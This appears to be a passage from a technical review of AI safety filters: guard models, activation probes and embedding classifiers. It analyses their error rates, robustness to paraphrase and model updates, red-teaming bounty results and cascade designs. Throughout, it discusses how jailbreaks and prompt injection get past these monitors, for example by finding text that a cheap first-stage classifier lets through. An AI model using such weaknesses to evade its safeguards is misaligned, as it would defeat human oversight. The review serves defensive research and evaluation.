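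Kadadekar measured the effect of topic by classifying responses from their prompts alone. On the full collections, before he matched the prompts, this gave AUCs of 0.68–0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.74–0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF, so a classifier can predict fairly well whether a response is unsafe without reading it. On the matched sets, the AUC fell to 0.52–0.55 on BeaverTails and 0.50 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The PKU-SafeRLHF result follows from the design, because both responses in a pair have the same prompt and so get the same score. On Aegis, where he fixed only the source of the labels, prompts alone gave 0.62–0.65, so some of the good results on Aegis responses in his first table may also come from topic.

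Akrout and colleagues found something similar on BeaverTails, though they don't describe matching prompts. Their best classifier labeled about 71% of cases correctly from the prompt alone and 78% from the response alone. Flagging everything would have been correct about 55% of the time. They describe the violations in BeaverTails as present only in the responses, but the classifier achieved more than half of its gain over that baseline using the prompts alone.

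A filter can legitimately use topic, because unsafe responses are more common on some topics in real traffic, and a filter that uses this will have better average error rates. The matched data exclude, by design, soup recipes and other prompts that never draw an unsafe answer, so Kadadekar's figures overstate how many responses a filter would block in ordinary use. The other studies mostly leave out harmless answers on dangerous topics.

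The same filter can produce both kinds of result. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's valid responses answer sensitive prompts like those in the matched sets, and a filter blocks 80% of these and 1% of the rest. It then blocks only 2.6% of valid responses overall. A developer who looked at this average would be satisfied, even though the filter would block four out of five valid responses to the nursing student's sensitive questions.

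### Do prompts give themselves away more than responses?

Most of the good results are for prompt filters, which detect harmful requests. An output filter has to detect whether the model complied. If someone asks how to take a fatal overdose and the chatbot refuses and suggests a helpline, the prompt is unsafe and the response is safe, though the two may share much of their vocabulary.

People often state their purpose in a request, which should make requests easier to classify. This may be why Ermellino and colleagues got such good results in finance, where the safe and unsafe prompts shared a broad subject. Mohammad and Bayazıt achieved an F1 of 91–96% on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts written to look like harmful ones. This result is the best evidence in these studies that a classifier can do more than detect sensitive topics, at least for prompts.

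Prompts are hard to classify when the harm is implicit. ToxiGen is a set of machine-written statements, both hostile and benign, about the same minority groups. The probes of Ermellino and colleagues reached an F1 of only 0.68–0.75 on it. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the texts are hostile. HERALD's F1 was similarly low, at 0.63–0.75, on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot.

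The two studies that used responses suggest that including the prompt does not by itself help a classifier. In the test by Akrout and colleagues, responses were more informative than prompts about whether a response was unsafe. When Kadadekar embedded the prompt and response together, the AUC of a method very similar to the safe-minus-unsafe direction fell for every encoder on both matched collections, for example from 0.67 to 0.62 with MiniLM on PKU-SafeRLHF. Adding the same prompt to both responses in a pair probably made their embeddings more alike. A prompt helps a classifier when it changes the meaning of the response or when some prompts are more likely than others to draw unsafe answers. The matched data remove most of the differences between prompts that would provide the second kind of help.

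A more important limitation is that the probes of Ermellino and colleagues, HERALD and *Reflex-Guard* were trained on labels for whether a *request* was harmful. Tests of that task don't measure how often an output filter would block a valid answer to a sensitive question.

### How much better features help

A language model's activations could contain distinctions that a small sentence encoder loses. Ermellino and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the same prompts with eight different models, which allows a fair comparison. For code generation, F1 was 0.73–0.83 with text encoders and 0.94–0.97 with generative language models. The gain on ToxiGen was much smaller, from 0.68–0.73 to 0.72–0.75. Better features evidently help most where the difference between safe and unsafe requests is explicit.

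Using all the layers instead of only the last raised HERALD's average F1 by 1.5 to 1.9 points. When Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced the learned harm directions with random ones, the average F1 dropped by about nine points, to 77–80%. The drop shows, as they conclude, that the learned directions matter. But a random direction has nothing to do with harm, so much of HERALD's score must come either from the proportion of harmful prompts in the test sets or from broad differences, such as topic and style, that affect the activations in almost every direction.

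Ermellino and colleagues also claim that their single direction plays a causal role in how the models represent safety. They moved the activations of unsafe prompts along the direction the probe had learned, and nearly all the verdicts changed to "safe". But the same probe gave the verdicts, and a long enough step straight towards a linear probe's boundary will always cross it. The experiment therefore measures how far the prompts are from the boundary, and the result would have been the same even if the models did not use the direction.

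Better features help on matched responses, but only to a limited extent. Replacing MiniLM's safe-minus-unsafe direction with a classifier trained on the larger Qwen model's embeddings raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.84 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but only from 0.59 to 0.70 on BeaverTails. Fine-tuning a whole language model may achieve more. Akrout and colleagues cite F1 scores of 87% on both Aegis and BeaverTails for such classifiers, compared with 73% and 80% for their own method on responses of any length. Those tests didn't match prompts either, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would remain if prompts were matched.

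### Why T3 succeeds where a single average fails

Kadadekar's proof doesn't rule out T3, even though T3, like the failed similarity score, learns only from safe examples. The proof concerns similarity to a single average, and he says it doesn't extend to methods that model how the safe embeddings are spread out.

Suppose safe embeddings vary a lot in their first number, with a standard deviation of 1, and very little in their second, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their average is (0, 0). A safe text at (1.5, 0) is 1.5 from the average, while an unsafe one at (0, 0.5) is only 0.5 from it, so plain distance wrongly rates the safe text as more unusual. Dividing each number by its standard deviation first changes the distances to 1.5 and 5, which puts the unsafe text farther from the average. This is a simple case of the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between the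 numbers.

Ganguly and colleagues compared the two distances on 10,000 safe instructions from Alpaca and 2,000 toxic texts from other datasets. Plain distance had an AUC of 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance 0.944. Plain distance is almost the same score that failed for Kadadekar. For embeddings of length 1,

$$\lVert z - \mu_s \rVert^2 = 1 + \lVert \mu_s \rVert^2 - 2\, z \cdot \mu_s,$$

so ranking texts by distance from the average gives the same order as ranking them by cosine. The score had an AUC of 0.46–0.55 on matched responses and 0.73 on texts from different sources. Taking the spread into account added another 0.21. The encoders weren't the same, so this split is rough, but it suggests that T3's success owes something to its data and something to its method.

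T3 follows the shape of the safe region more closely than either distance. Safe texts can form many separate clusters, which a single average would treat as one. T3 draws a ball around each safe example, just large enough to reach that example's $k$-th nearest safe neighbour. Two measurements record whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. Two more use a ball around the new prompt and the safe examples inside it. Taking these four measurements with each of three encoders gives twelve numbers per prompt, and T3 flags a prompt when its numbers are unusual for safe text.

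The ball around a new prompt extends to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the *other test prompts*. If the harmful prompts all come from one dataset, they are close together, so their balls are small and contain few safe examples. This probably makes them easier to detect than harmful prompts in real traffic, which would be rarer and less alike.

No method can learn from safe examples alone where the unsafe texts are, so T3 relies on the assumption that unsafe texts are unlike safe ones. Ganguly and colleagues argue that prompts designed to get around a model's training have to depart from natural language. That is plausible for garbled or strangely formatted prompts, but clear instructions for an overdose are also natural language. The best evidence that T3 does more than flag unfamiliar text is its result on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that filters often block, where it reportedly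 reduced wrongful refusals by 75% compared with traditional methods.

A test on matched responses would be much harder for T3, because each unsafe response would have safe ones on the same topic nearby. Its developers would also have to decide what to include among the safe examples, such as clinical accounts of overdoses. If they include these, instructions for causing an overdose will have close safe neighbours and may pass. If they don't, T3 will tend to flag the clinical accounts as well.

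## Experiments that change the text or the encoder slightly

A filter should block "How can I kill a person?" and allow "How can I kill a Python process?", although the wording is almost the same. It should also make the same decision on two wordings of the same answer. Researchers test both by making small edits to a text and checking whether the decision changes only when it should. Other experiments keep the text fixed and change the encoder, which moves every embedding.

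### Edits that should change the verdict

The question about Python comes from XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023 to measure how often chatbots refuse harmless requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes it as 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as figurative language and historical events, and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. A filter that reacts to the word "kill" will get one of the two groups wrong. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, is larger but doesn't match safe prompts with unsafe ones that use the same words. Its hard subset has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign, and another subset has 655 toxic prompts.

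Some recent guard models (language models, such as Llama Guard, fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe) do well on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) introduces ARBITER, which writes a short argument for each verdict before choosing one. For the other models in the table, the paper gives only precision and recall, which determine their false-positive rates if each model classified all 450 prompts.

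| Guard model | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 20% | 3.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| GradSafe | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| RLShield (Llama 2, 7B) | 3.5% | 11.6% |
| RLShield (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 9% | 3.6% |
| ARBITER | 3.0% | 4.8% |

ARBITER missed 6 of the 200 unsafe prompts and flagged 12 of the 250 safe ones, so most of these pairs can be separated. It takes 0.66 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as a guard model that answers directly, which takes 0.07 seconds.

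The result didn't carry over to another dataset, Aegis 2.0, where the same version of ARBITER missed 8% of unsafe prompts and flagged 38% of safe ones. Some of these false positives may come from a difference in policy, because ARBITER had learned from a different dataset's labels.

Tsatsos found a similar problem with linear probes. He trained them on XSTest using the activations of four language models, and tested them on types of XSTest prompt left out of training. Their AUCs were 0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the characters in the prompt. On OR-Bench, the probes' AUCs fell to 0.67–0.84 and the character classifier's fell to 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes caught 59–81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and flagged 29–42% of the hard benign ones, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Thresholds chosen to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest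 prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

Published false-positive rates on OR-Bench vary widely. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 22 of 1,000 prompts, or 2.2%. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a chatbot protected by an 8-billion-parameter guard model did not answer 35% of 400 prompts. The second figure includes refusals by the chatbot itself, and the two papers may have used different guard models and different parts of OR-Bench. A low rate can also mean that a guard model is permissive. *HE-Guardrail* concludes this about two other filters, which rejected almost nothing.

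Alarming words still affect guard models' verdicts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of benign prompts containing words that are common in attempts to hijack a model. IBM's guard model, Granite, flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. The exact rates are uncertain because they represent only 2 and 12 prompts out of about 113, but Qwen3Guard and WildGuard also flagged more prompts as the number of such words rose. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its guard model flagged prompts that used phrases such as "burn it down" figuratively. A notable portion of the model's other false positives arguably deserved flagging, including some prompts about covert poisoning, so some of the apparent errors came from the benchmark's labels.

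XSTest and OR-Bench test verdicts on prompts, whereas an output filter classifies responses. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined about 42,000 responses from seven models. When the prompt was labeled malicious, the response was safe at least 93% of the time, so a filter that blocked every response to such a prompt would mostly block safe ones. Guard models can make a milder version of this mistake, since *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that they were more likely to call a response harmful when the prompt was harmful, whether or not the response itself was harmful.

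Responses also seem harder to classify than prompts. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, final responses and the reasoning that models write before responding. Fourteen did best on prompts. PolyGuard-8B, for example, had an F1 of 91% on prompts and 84% on final responses. Matched pairs, which *TRACE* doesn't use, would probably lower both figures.

*PGuard* (2026) has the most relevant figures for ordinary use. It tested several versions of a guard model on real benign text, and they blocked 3.7–5.1% of queries and 2.3–2.8% of responses. At 2.3%, a filter would block 23,000 of every million valid responses.

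### Edits that should leave the verdict alone

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) introduces a systematic test of rewording with an example of two chatbot refusals. The guard model in the example gives higher scores to safer text, the reverse of the usual convention, and counts anything below 0.5 as unsafe. It scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41.

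A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrased responses to prompts from ToxiGen and then judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. Those it rejected were discarded. Six guard models, two sizes each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, scored the remaining texts. A response counted as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases got the opposite verdict.

| Original safety score | Responses with at least one flip, range over six guard models |
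|---|---|
| 0.75 or more (confidently safe) | 0.06–0.8% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 24–83% |
| 0.25 or less (confidently unsafe) | 36–75% |

Flips are expected in the middle row because those responses are close to the boundary. The last row is more worrying because it includes only responses the guard models had confidently classified as unsafe. If the original classifications were right and the meaning didn't change, each of those flips turned a correct block into a false negative. The confidently safe responses hardly ever flipped, so in this test rewording caused far more false negatives than false positives, relative to the size of each group.

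These rates probably overstate the problem. They count a response as flipped even if only one of many paraphrases changed the verdict, so the chance that any single paraphrase changes it is lower. Rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that few responses were confidently unsafe.

Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos checked their judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs that the judge accepted met the similarity level they had chosen as their standard. That share rose to 92% when they kept only the judge's most confident decisions, but the judge then found less than 7% of the true paraphrases. One of the published examples rewrites "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access". The first could be a hostile remark about immigrants and the second is ordinary security advice, so a guard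 model can reasonably score them differently.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that guard models sometimes reversed their verdicts when harmless reference documents appeared alongside the text.

### Training on the hard cases

Developers can add near-boundary examples to the training data, such as hard negatives, which are harmless texts that closely resemble harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a prompt filter built around such examples. Its developers divided their policy into 2,940 subcategories and, for each harmful one, generated benign prompts that kept the topic and vocabulary but changed the user's purpose. This should stop a classifier from relying on topic. That reliance probably explained many of the good results in the previous section.

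The developers measured average rates of 4.3% false positives and 9.5% false negatives for the smaller version of HaloGuard across seven collections of prompts. The larger version had 3.5% false positives. These averages reflect the whole training method, which also included text in 46 languages and adversarial examples, so they don't isolate the effect of the hard negatives.

*Shieldstral* (2026) creates pairs by keeping the text and changing the policy the classifier applies. A violent text becomes a positive example for a question about violence and a negative one for a question about fraud. Every text breaks few policies, so this method produces far more negatives than positives. That imbalance could make the classifier too permissive, so the developers repeat each positive example with a reworded question.

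Contrastive training changes the embeddings themselves, much as text encoders learn from matching pairs. *UniGuard* (2026) applied it to different views of the same safety case and found that it worked better than training the model only to give those views similar predictions, and better than moving all safe texts towards one average embedding and all unsafe texts towards another. The developers explain that unsafe cases are too varied for a single average, which fits Kadadekar's finding that one average describes safe responses poorly.

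*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) uses a guard model's mistakes to find hard training examples. The model classified each training prompt four times and was right every time on 85% of them. The researchers then retrained it with extra copies of the prompts it had classified correctly two or three of the four times, and they describe the improvement as "marginal but meaningful".

Pinneri and Louizos train guard models to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. They choose a target score $\hat{p}$ for each set of $n$ paraphrases and minimise the average distance from it:

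$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|.$$

The results depend on the training target. Suppose three paraphrases of an unsafe response have safety scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.4, so training towards the mean makes the two correct scores less confident. With this target, the guard models became more consistent partly by calling more texts safe, and their accuracy on BeaverTails fell by about 1%. The researchers' preferred rule treats 0.9 as an outlier and sets the target near the lower scores, at about 0.15. With that rule, flip rates fell by 45–81%, and accuracy rose by about 2.5% on average.

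A filter can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. ShieldGemma's flip rate fell by about half in the larger version and by four fifths in the smaller one, but both still classified only 49% of BeaverTails responses correctly.

The training also increased false positives for some models. The next table shows how often confidently safe responses flipped to "unsafe" when the researchers rewrote them in styles absent from the training data, such as legal language.

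| Guard model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 11.5% | 10.2% |

The rate rose for three of the six models. A developer who tested only on ordinary paraphrases would have missed this, because confidently safe responses almost never flipped on those paraphrases.

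Training directly against false negatives can have worse side effects. Zenity Labs' *Moving The Decision Boundary of LLM Safety Classifiers* describes a classifier for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) trained to move the activations of missed attacks towards those of detected ones. Detection rose from about 30% to 99% on attacks like those in the training data, and the new classifier had the highest AUC among those compared on other datasets. But it gave some benign inputs extremely high scores, and when the lab set thresholds that allowed only 0.1% false positives, an existing classifier with a lower AUC did better. The lab had used only malicious examples to find and correct the misses, which may be why scores for benign inputs rose. It recommends this training when people review the flagged inputs, but considers it risky for automatic blocking.

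### A claim that tiny changes in the encoder break the classifier

A probe uses the activations of the AI model it guards, so its input changes whenever the developer updates that model. If a filter has its own encoder, its embeddings change only when the developer replaces that encoder. In both cases, the classifier keeps the weights it learned from the old embeddings.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, claim that even a very small change makes such a classifier useless. They computed embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, with two Qwen language models. They scaled each embedding to length 1 and trained a logistic regression on 7,000 of them. They changed the test embeddings in three ways, each with a size $\sigma$. They added independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, added one fixed vector of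 length $\sigma$ to every embedding, or rotated all the embeddings by a small angle. After each change, they scaled the embeddings back to length 1.

The AUC fell from 0.85–0.90 to 0.50 at $\sigma = 0.028$ and stayed near 0.50 for larger changes. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. The researchers call these silent failures because a developer who monitored only confidence would hardly notice them.

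They describe $\sigma = 0.02$ as a change of about 1°, which is wrong for the independent noise. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 numbers has a typical length of $0.02 \times \sqrt{896} = 0.60$. It is almost perpendicular to the embedding, whose length is 1, so it turns the embedding by about $\arctan(0.60) = 31°$. An angle of 1° would require noise of 0.0006 per number.

| Change at $\sigma = 0.02$ | Length of the change | Angle |
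|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in every number | 0.60 | 31° |
| The same vector added to every embedding | 0.02 | At most about 1° |
| Rotation | 0.03 | About 2° |

The three changes differ in length by a factor of up to 30, yet the paper reports a similar collapse in AUC for all of them. The result for the fixed vector is especially hard to believe. Adding the same vector $\sigma v$ to every embedding changes every score by the same amount, $\sigma\, w \cdot v$, which leaves the AUC unchanged. Scaling the embeddings back to length 1 changes the order of the scores only slightly, because the scaling factors differ by at most a few percent at this $\sigma$ and usually by much less.

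Such a shift could still ruin the classifier's *accuracy* at its old threshold, but a new threshold would repair the damage.

Sahoo and colleagues explain the collapse with a signal-to-noise ratio. They assume that a typical score is 1 away from the threshold and that the weights have length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Then

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{1}{d\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{896 \times 0.02^2} = 2.79.$$

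They say that classification falls to chance below a ratio of about 3, but at a ratio of 2.79 the score is $\sqrt{2.79} = 1.67$ standard deviations of noise from the threshold. The noise changes the verdict on such a text with probability $\Phi(-1.67)$, or about 5%. In the two-curve model, this much noise would lower an AUC of 0.88 to about 0.84.

The calculation also leaves out a step that makes the noise more harmful. Before training, the researchers standardised the embeddings by subtracting each number's average over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. In an embedding of length 1 with 896 numbers, each number has a typical magnitude of 0.033, so the standard deviations are typically at most about 0.033. Dividing by 0.033 turns noise of 0.02 into 0.6 standard deviations.

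If all the embeddings point in similar directions, the standard deviations are smaller and the noise matters more. The next table shows the estimated AUC after adding noise, starting from 0.88 and assuming that the numbers vary independently and by similar amounts.

| Average cosine between two embeddings | Noise, in standard deviations | Expected AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.71 |
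| 0.99 | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 19 | 0.52 |

Standardisation could therefore explain a large fall in AUC from independent noise. A collapse to chance would require almost identical embeddings, or a classifier that depends on small differences between strongly correlated numbers. Standardisation might also make the small rotation more damaging, because the rotation could mix a few very large values into the other numbers. It can't explain the collapse with a fixed vector, since every embedding still shifts by the same amount after division by fixed standard deviations. The published result for that case probably comes from an error in the code or from an experiment that differed from the description. The code is public, so other researchers could check.

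The confidence figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports an accuracy of 51.7% and high-confidence errors on 38.4% of the test comments. If both figures describe the same test, 80% of the errors had high confidence, rather than the reported 72%. The general warning is still reasonable, because logistic regression bases its confidence on how far a score is from the threshold, and noise can move a score to the wrong side without leaving it any closer to the threshold.

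Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, makes toxic and harmless texts harder to separate. But their untuned model had 0.6 billion parameters and their tuned one had 4 billion, so size could explain some or all of the difference. They acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently from their simulated drift.

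### What happens after a real update

Tsatsos tested real updates by training probes on four language models and applying them, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned version, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by further training on text written by its stronger R1 model. He also found that the direction from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17–35°.

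The probes still worked, with AUC changing by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench. If the safe and unsafe activations form two round, normally distributed clouds, a probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them when the direction rotates by an angle $\theta$. At 30° that share is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation, more than the angles predicted, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the score.

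His results also count against the claim about instruction tuning. For each of the four models, a new probe trained on the instruction-tuned version had an AUC on XSTest 0.016 to 0.052 higher than the original probe had on the untuned version of the same size. He tested harmful requests, so tuning could still have a different effect on how well probes classify toxic comments.

The threshold was less reliable than the ranking. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of the hard benign prompts in OR-Bench when applied to the original models and 38–68% when applied to the reasoning models, even though the AUC hardly changed. A developer who updates a model may be able to keep the old probe, but should reset its threshold using labeled examples from the new model.

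## Developers' tests of full-scale classifiers

Large developers can run a filter on real traffic and pay hundreds of people to attack it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published results from such tests. Their filters cover narrow policies, such as help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and some block well under 1% of ordinary conversations. This low rate is compatible with the poor results on matched responses, because few ordinary users ask about these subjects.

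### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's first design. It starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what the filter should allow and block. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and prohibits purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers automatically translate and reword these texts, add a pool of ordinary harmless text, and train the classifiers on the result. To change the policy, they edit the rules and generate new data.

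Adding examples generated from the permitted list improved the detection of attacks by over 40%. Like HaloGuard's hard negatives, these examples expose the classifier to harmless texts on sensitive subjects.

The system had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. After every token, the response classifier estimated how likely the complete response was to be harmful, and the system stopped the response once this estimate passed a threshold. The system could not take back text the user had already received.

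The researchers were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain. They offered outside testers, or red-teamers, up to $15,000 per report for trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

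That filter also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product. The researchers then built another version with smaller classifiers and a narrower policy. The paper's abstract reports both the red-teaming hours and the low refusal rate, but the hours come from testing the first filter and the refusal rate comes from the later version.

| | Version that people attacked | Later version |
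|---|---|---|
| Policy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | About 4,720 hours of human red-teaming | Automatically generated attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak found | Successful attacks fell from 86% to under 5% |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter |
| Extra computation | Not stated | 23.7% |

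The 0.38 points are about 19 of 5,000 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6. The filter added far more refusals on chemistry. It blocked another 3.4% of a sample of users' chemistry conversations, 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. A working chemist could therefore have had a much worse experience than the average user. When Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes at the same detection rate, the larger ones generally blocked fewer of these questions. Some of the overlap therefore came from the classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry and could be reduced.

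### Reading the prompt and response together

Further testing showed that Anthropic's first design was weak because its output classifier read only the response, without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate prompt and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with whatever the model has written so far. It needed no special training, since the existing prompt classifier also worked on whole exchanges. It used 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now read every response.

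The researchers then reduced the computation the system needed in two steps, first with a cascade of two exchange classifiers and then with a probe. They ran a bounty programme on each version and counted a failure as serious if one prompting method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Serious failures | Testers' queries | Failures per 100,000 queries | Refusals in real traffic | Computation, relative to the old pair |
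|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The failure rates are based on very few failures. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable per query, a difference at least this large in the newest one's favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time. For the last two systems, the researchers also replaced half of the questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave testers practice questions with marking schemes. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the table may understate the improvement.

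The evidence on refusals is stronger because it comes from real traffic, but the improvement is smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.050% with the 0.38% from 2025. Their own implementation of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, a more comparable figure, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. The final system also refuses more than the two before it.

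At 0.050%, the filter blocks 500 of every million exchanges. Some of these blocks are correct, and the paper doesn't estimate how many.

### Judging a response before it is finished

A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the chatbot has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

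Training such a probe is hard because it has to score every token, but the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two responses share a harmless opening and one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the predicted probability of harm for that opening towards 50%, since one of the two responses is labeled harmful.

The researchers made two changes. The probe computes a score $z_t$ at each token $t$, and they average it over 16 tokens:

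$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

A single odd word then has little effect. They also weight the training error at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

If the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 2, the weights are 0.25%, 0.25% and 99.5%. In a harmful response, training therefore concentrates on the passage where the harm appears and gives little weight to the opening. In a harmless response, nearly all the weight falls on the highest score, so training strongly penalizes false alarms. This suits a filter that stops the response as soon as the score gets too high.

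On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe, which did almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model. Although both had thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifier did.

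Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the scores of two separate language models, probably because the probe's errors overlapped less with Haiku's. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, though equal weights did nearly as well. The test also used recorded attacks, which are easier to stop than attacks from people who can adapt to the new defence.

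### What a cascade can and can't fix

A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on everything, and one that needs more compute only on what the first one flags. The first classifier can have many false positives, because a flag leads to another check rather than a refusal.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a million responses are unsafe. The first classifier, which uses little compute, flags 95% of the unsafe responses and 10% of the valid ones. The second classifier, which uses more compute, blocks 96% of the unsafe responses it receives and 0.5% of the valid ones it receives.

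| | Unsafe | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by the cheap classifier | 950 | 99,900 |
| Blocked by the expensive classifier | 912 | About 500 |
| Delivered to users | 88 | About 998,500 |

The cascade blocks only 0.05% of valid responses, but it misses 8.8% of unsafe ones. Of the 88 misses, 50 never reached the expensive classifier. If $r_1$ is the share of unsafe responses that the cheap classifier flags and $r_2$ is the share of those that the expensive one blocks, the cascade catches

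$$r_1 r_2 = 0.95 \times 0.96 = 0.912.$$

Since $r_2$ can't exceed 1, the cascade can't catch more than $r_1$. Even a perfect second classifier would leave the first classifier's 50 misses. An attacker who finds a text that the first classifier allows has got past the whole cascade.

The 0.05%, or 500 responses, also depends on the second classifier being no more likely to block a valid response that the first has flagged. Both classifiers probably react to the same sensitive subjects, so the true number should be higher. If the second classifier alone would block 0.5% of all valid responses, or 4,995, and the first flags every one of these, the cascade blocks all 4,995.

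Lowering the first classifier's threshold reduces its misses but sends more responses to the second, and how much compute this adds depends on the design. In Anthropic's cascade of two exchange classifiers, the first uses about a third as much compute as the second and flags about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore uses $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of that. In the final system, a probe that uses almost no compute does the first screening and flags 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055. This agrees with the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. With this probe, the developer could send 30% of traffic to the second classifier and still use less compute than the older cascade.

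For flagged exchanges, the final system averages the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the language model's at 45%. A language model score that strongly indicates an exchange is safe can therefore outweigh a probe score that weakly indicates it is harmful.

### Long prompts and Google's probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes Google uses in public versions of Gemini. These probes read only prompts, but probes on long responses could have some of the same problems.

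The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts. They tested the probes on short prompts, on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code, and on conversations that turn malicious over several messages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Valid long prompts flagged | Attacks over several messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
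| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
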